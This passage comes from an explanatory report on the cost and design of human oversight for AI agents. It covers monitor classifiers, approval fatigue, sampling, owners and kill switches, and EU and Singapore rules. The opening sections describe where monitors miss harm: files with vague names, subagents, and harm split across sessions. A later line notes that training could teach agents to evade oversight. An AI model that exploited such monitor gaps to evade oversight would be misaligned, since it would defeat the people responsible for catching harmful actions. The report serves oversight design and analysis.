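Auto mode's classifier receives the earlier tool calls in a session, so it could connect the export with the sharing. But if the file has a vague name, the classifier may not be able to tell what the file contains, because it doesn't receive the tool results that would show this. Auto-review's reviewer can receive tool output, but it runs only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. If the export and the save need no approval, which is possible, the reviewer wouldn't run until the agent asked to share the folder, and it would have to identify the problem from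 the history.

Anthropic has dealt with part of this problem by giving the classifier selected facts. For example, the classifier now receives a list of the project's unsaved changes before a command that could discard them. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public or private. This works for known risks, but someone has to anticipate which facts will matter.

Subagents can hide how steps are connected, because a subagent receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user. Auto mode therefore checks a task when the main agent hands it over, when it can still compare the task with the user's original request. After the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history and warns the main agent if something looks wrong, but by then the subagent has already acted.

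A harmful sequence is easier to catch if several of its steps look risky. If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of flagging each of three steps, it will flag at least one 88% of the time. In one of OpenAI's harder tests, Auto-review caught 96.1% of harmful runs, but that figure includes every run in which it would have rejected at least one action, even if that action came after the damage.

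Harm can also build up across separate runs. Suppose 500 agents each issue a $40 refund to the same account. Each refund is within the per-payment limit, but together they cost $20,000. A monitor that examines one session at a time can't detect this, however capable its model is. A simple rule at the gateway that limits each account to $400 in refunds a day, totaled across all agents, would block the eleventh refund in a day. The same rule applied to the log would only report the loss afterward.

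## How much human oversight can a company afford?

Suppose an agent run costs $7 and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends 10 minutes checking the result. The check costs $10, or 59% of the $17 total. If the company switches to a model that costs $1 a run, the total falls to $11, and the check makes up 91% of it. Cutting the cost of the run by 86% therefore reduces the total by only 35%.

The company would save much more by dropping the check. A budget of $17,000 a day pays for 1,000 checked runs at the old price. At the new price, it pays for about 1,550 checked runs or 17,000 unchecked ones. Cheaper agents therefore increase the pressure to check less.

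A $10 check is worthwhile if it prevents more than $10 in losses on average, regardless of the price of the run. If serious errors cost $5,000 each and reviewers catch 90% of them, the check pays for itself when more than about one run in 450 contains such an error. If only one run in 100,000 does, the check saves an average of 4.5 cents.

### Four ways to check 1,000 runs a day

A company can have people approve every action, approve only risky actions, review finished work, or review a sample of it. The table assumes that each run has 100 actions, seven of them risky (about the same share as in OpenAI's example of automatic review). It also assumes that reviewing a finished run takes 10 minutes and that each person spends all of an eight-hour day checking.

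| Arrangement | Time per check | Hours a day | People | Cost per run | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 10 seconds | 278 | 35 | $16.67 | Dangerous actions approved out of habit, and wrong results |
| Approve risky actions | 30 seconds | 58 | 7 | $3.50 | Harmful actions that nobody classed as risky, and wrong results |
| Review all finished work | 10 minutes | 167 | 21 | $10.00 | Harm that has already happened, such as a sent email |
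| Review 5% of finished work | 10 minutes | 8 | 1 | $0.50 | Most one-off errors |

Approving every action costs the most, even if each approval takes only 10 seconds, which is too little time to understand a complicated command. It also adds an hour and 40 minutes to a run with 100 actions if the approver takes a minute to respond each time. Neither kind of approval would catch a wrong sales figure, because an agent can produce one through actions that are all harmless.

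Having a person approve only risky actions costs about a fifth as much as having them approve every action, but a rule or a monitor has to pick out the risky ones. Suppose a monitor flags 83% of harmful actions, as Claude Code's auto mode did in one test, and a person reviews those and rejects half. Together they stop about 42% of harmful actions. If the monitor blocked the actions itself, it would stop all 83%, although it would also block some useful work. Adding a person who can overrule the monitor can therefore make a system less safe if that person isn't paying attention.

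Reviewing finished work suits jobs that the company can undo, such as a code change that has not yet gone live. But the reviewers can become a bottleneck. If they can check 800 results a day and the agents produce 1,000, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After 20 working days, 4,000 results are waiting, and a new one waits five days to be checked. A company can prevent this by stopping its agents from starting new jobs once a set number of results are waiting.

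Sampling is cheap, and it works best against common errors. If 2% of runs contain an error, a daily random sample of 50 runs has a 64% chance of including at least one. If only one run in 1,000 does, the chance falls to 5%, and the company waits an average of 20 days to find the first case. A fault that affects half of all runs would almost certainly turn up the same day, but by then hundreds of customers might have received bad results. Sampling therefore helps a company decide whether to keep using an agent, but it does little for customers whose runs were not in the sample.

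### How people oversee agents in practice

The table doesn't account for how carefully people review an agent's requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when the decision is large enough to think about.

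Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each did coding work in a test environment, and partway through, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. This decline is called approval fatigue. People who keep receiving harmless requests stop reading them.

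In this experiment, the testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode had missed, so adding human approval to auto mode would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But He, Agarwal and colleagues found something similar at a software company, where reviewers increasingly approved code changes without comment as their workload doubled.

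According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told it to stop asking about terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore have less oversight than one that requires it for only a few, unless it also prevents employees from turning off the checks.

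Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder emphasized that the increase in interruptions was small. The reasons for interrupting suggest that safety was seldom the main concern. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Even experienced users left 91% of the stretches uninterrupted, and the data can't show how many of those they were watching.

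The same study covers nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved in work where errors are probably harder to spot. Claude itself classified the calls from limited information, and a person can count as "involved" without reading anything.

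### Fewer and better approvals

Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 800 of the 100,000 daily calls at the company with 1,000 runs a day would be irreversible. Approving each one in 30 seconds would take less than seven hours, or one person's working day. But the share depends heavily on the work. Nearly half of the calls in the study were for software engineering, and an agent that emails customers would take irreversible actions much more often.

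The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends saving approvals for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual ones, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. It recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and a written reason before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

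One of the framework's case studies describes how the company Dayos sorts support tickets:

- **60% of tickets**, such as password resets, go to an agent with no engineer involved. A reviewer audits some of them every two weeks.
- **30%**, such as failed connections between programs, go to an agent that finds the cause and proposes a repair. An engineer has to approve it.
- **10%**, such as security changes, go only to people.

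For 1,000 tickets a day, 300 approvals at 10 minutes each would take 50 hours, compared with 167 hours to review every ticket. The case study doesn't report how many errors got through. Dayos considers password resets fully reversible, but changing the password again wouldn't undo what an impostor did with it during the two weeks before an audit.

IMDA also recommends checking the people who approve agents' actions. A company can track how often each person rejects or changes an action and how long each decision takes. Someone who approves 200 requests in a row, spending two seconds on each, probably isn't reading them. But a low rejection rate can also mean that the agent works well, so a company can't be sure from these figures whether someone is reading the requests.

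A company can test its reviewers more directly by planting errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and ensuring that a wrong approval has no effect. Without such a test, it can't know whether its reviewers catch 90% of errors or 14%. If a reviewer gets 20 planted errors in a month and catches 18, the true catch rate probably lies between 68% and 99%. At 10 minutes each, the 20 reviews take a little over three hours.

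The company with 1,000 runs a day could have people approve 800 irreversible actions and review 5% of finished work. That would take about 15 hours a day and cost 90 cents a run. If each run costs $1 before oversight, people would still account for 47% of the total cost, but the company would need two people instead of 21. This combination doesn't suit legal advice or other work in which every result has to be right.

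Some engineers already divide their attention this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one, Kai, who runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks on them when needed. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on Kai's behalf, Kai goes back to approving each review, because a mistake there affects other teams.

### Who answers for an agent?

Reviewers can find errors, but someone also needs the authority to correct the agent or shut it down. A company can afford this because it assigns an owner to each agent rather than to each run. If 20 agents, each with its own job and instructions, produce 1,000 runs a day, the company needs at most 20 owners. At 15 minutes a week per agent, the owners would spend a total of five hours a week on this work.

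A named owner decides what the agent is for and deals with its mistakes. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keeping all identities in a central list. A supervising agent can't take responsibility, so a person must ultimately be responsible for both agents. A department is also a weak choice, because each member may assume that someone else is reading the alerts. In PwC Singapore's system for drafting reports, one of IMDA's case studies, a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use, while subject specialists approve the text.

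A separate budget shows the owner when the agent's costs change. In a shared account, an agent that wastes $59 a day could go unnoticed among hundreds that work properly. The owner can also compare each week's spending with the amount of accepted work, which a company-wide cap on employees' spending doesn't allow.

Giving each agent **its own credentials**, such as an account and keys, lets an investigator tell its actions from an employee's. It also lets the company cut off one agent without stopping the others. IMDA advises that an agent shouldn't have more permissions than the person who authorizes it. The agent's permissions also need a limit on quantity, because an employee who may issue refunds might issue 20 a day, while an agent with the same permission could issue 20,000.

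An expiry date on access stops agents that everyone has forgotten. IMDA recommends permissions that last for a limited time or a single session. If owners must renew an agent's access every 90 days, an agent whose owner has left the company will stop within that time. The company should warn owners in advance, or the expiry could interrupt a payroll run.

The data privacy company Terminal 3 combines several of these controls in its own payroll agent, according to another IMDA case study. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues a digital authorization for that cycle only. It sets which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the maximum total transfer. Hardware outside the agent's control then blocks anything beyond those limits. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, and the case study doesn't report any results.

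**Someone able to stop the agent** has to be on duty whenever it runs. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour cost more than $800 a minute, so stopping it the next morning would have been too late. The person on duty needs permission to revoke the agent's credentials and turn off any machines it has rented, and should practice doing both. Many companies may be unprepared for this. In VentureBeat's survey of 107 enterprises, about a fifth said they controlled agents' spending only by monitoring it afterward.

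### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed their start from August 2, 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the general rules for AI systems and models cover them. Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends on its intended use, regardless of the size or price of its model.

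According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the listed areas include employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, biometrics, law enforcement, migration and justice. They cover an agent that sifts job applications, but usually wouldn't cover one that repairs software or processes invoices. A company can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve the agent's shortlist. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

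The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds its own agent for sifting job applications can be both.

Article 14 concerns how the provider designs the system. Its overseers must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also be able to interpret its output, override it and halt it safely with a stop button or similar means, according to activeMind.legal's version.

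The article also requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. Awareness may not be enough, because people in Anthropic's experiment did much worse after 50 requests, and the deployer decides how many a reviewer handles in a day.

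**Article 26** sets the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a company that uses a high-risk system has to:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- suspend the system and notify the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that even correct use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk;
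- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace;
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Storing logs is cheap, since the full histories of 1,000 example runs a day would take up only about 160 gigabytes after six months. Competent overseers cost far more, but for most systems neither article requires a person to approve every action or specifies how many checks to make. A company could therefore have its overseers check only a sample for part of the work, if it could show that they could still notice problems and intervene. The rules haven't taken effect, so it is unknown how strictly the authorities will judge this.

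*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* also exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterward. An agent whose owner replaces its model or gives it new tools might lose this exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

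Some of the Act's other rules already cover ordinary agents. Companies have to take measures to help their staff understand AI, although the July regulation removed any need to guarantee a particular level of understanding. Since August 2, 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content.

### Guidance from Singapore

Singapore's framework for agents is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. The government announced the framework on January 22, 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. The framework is more specific about agents than Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, and it isn't limited to high-risk uses.

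| Document | Status in December 2026 | Whom it concerns | Main point on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Law, applies now | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support staff's understanding of AI |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Law, applies from the same dates | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent people, monitor, keep logs and report incidents |
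| Singapore's framework | Guidance, current | Any organization that deploys agents | Require approval at important points and audit the approvers |

IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends limiting what an agent can do before deciding how closely to watch it, and it prefers access controls to written instructions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses enforcing limits on an agent's permissions outside the model, and warns that reinforcement learning could teach an agent to evade oversight. Such limits also save labor, because if an agent can't send payments, nobody has to spend 30 seconds approving each one.
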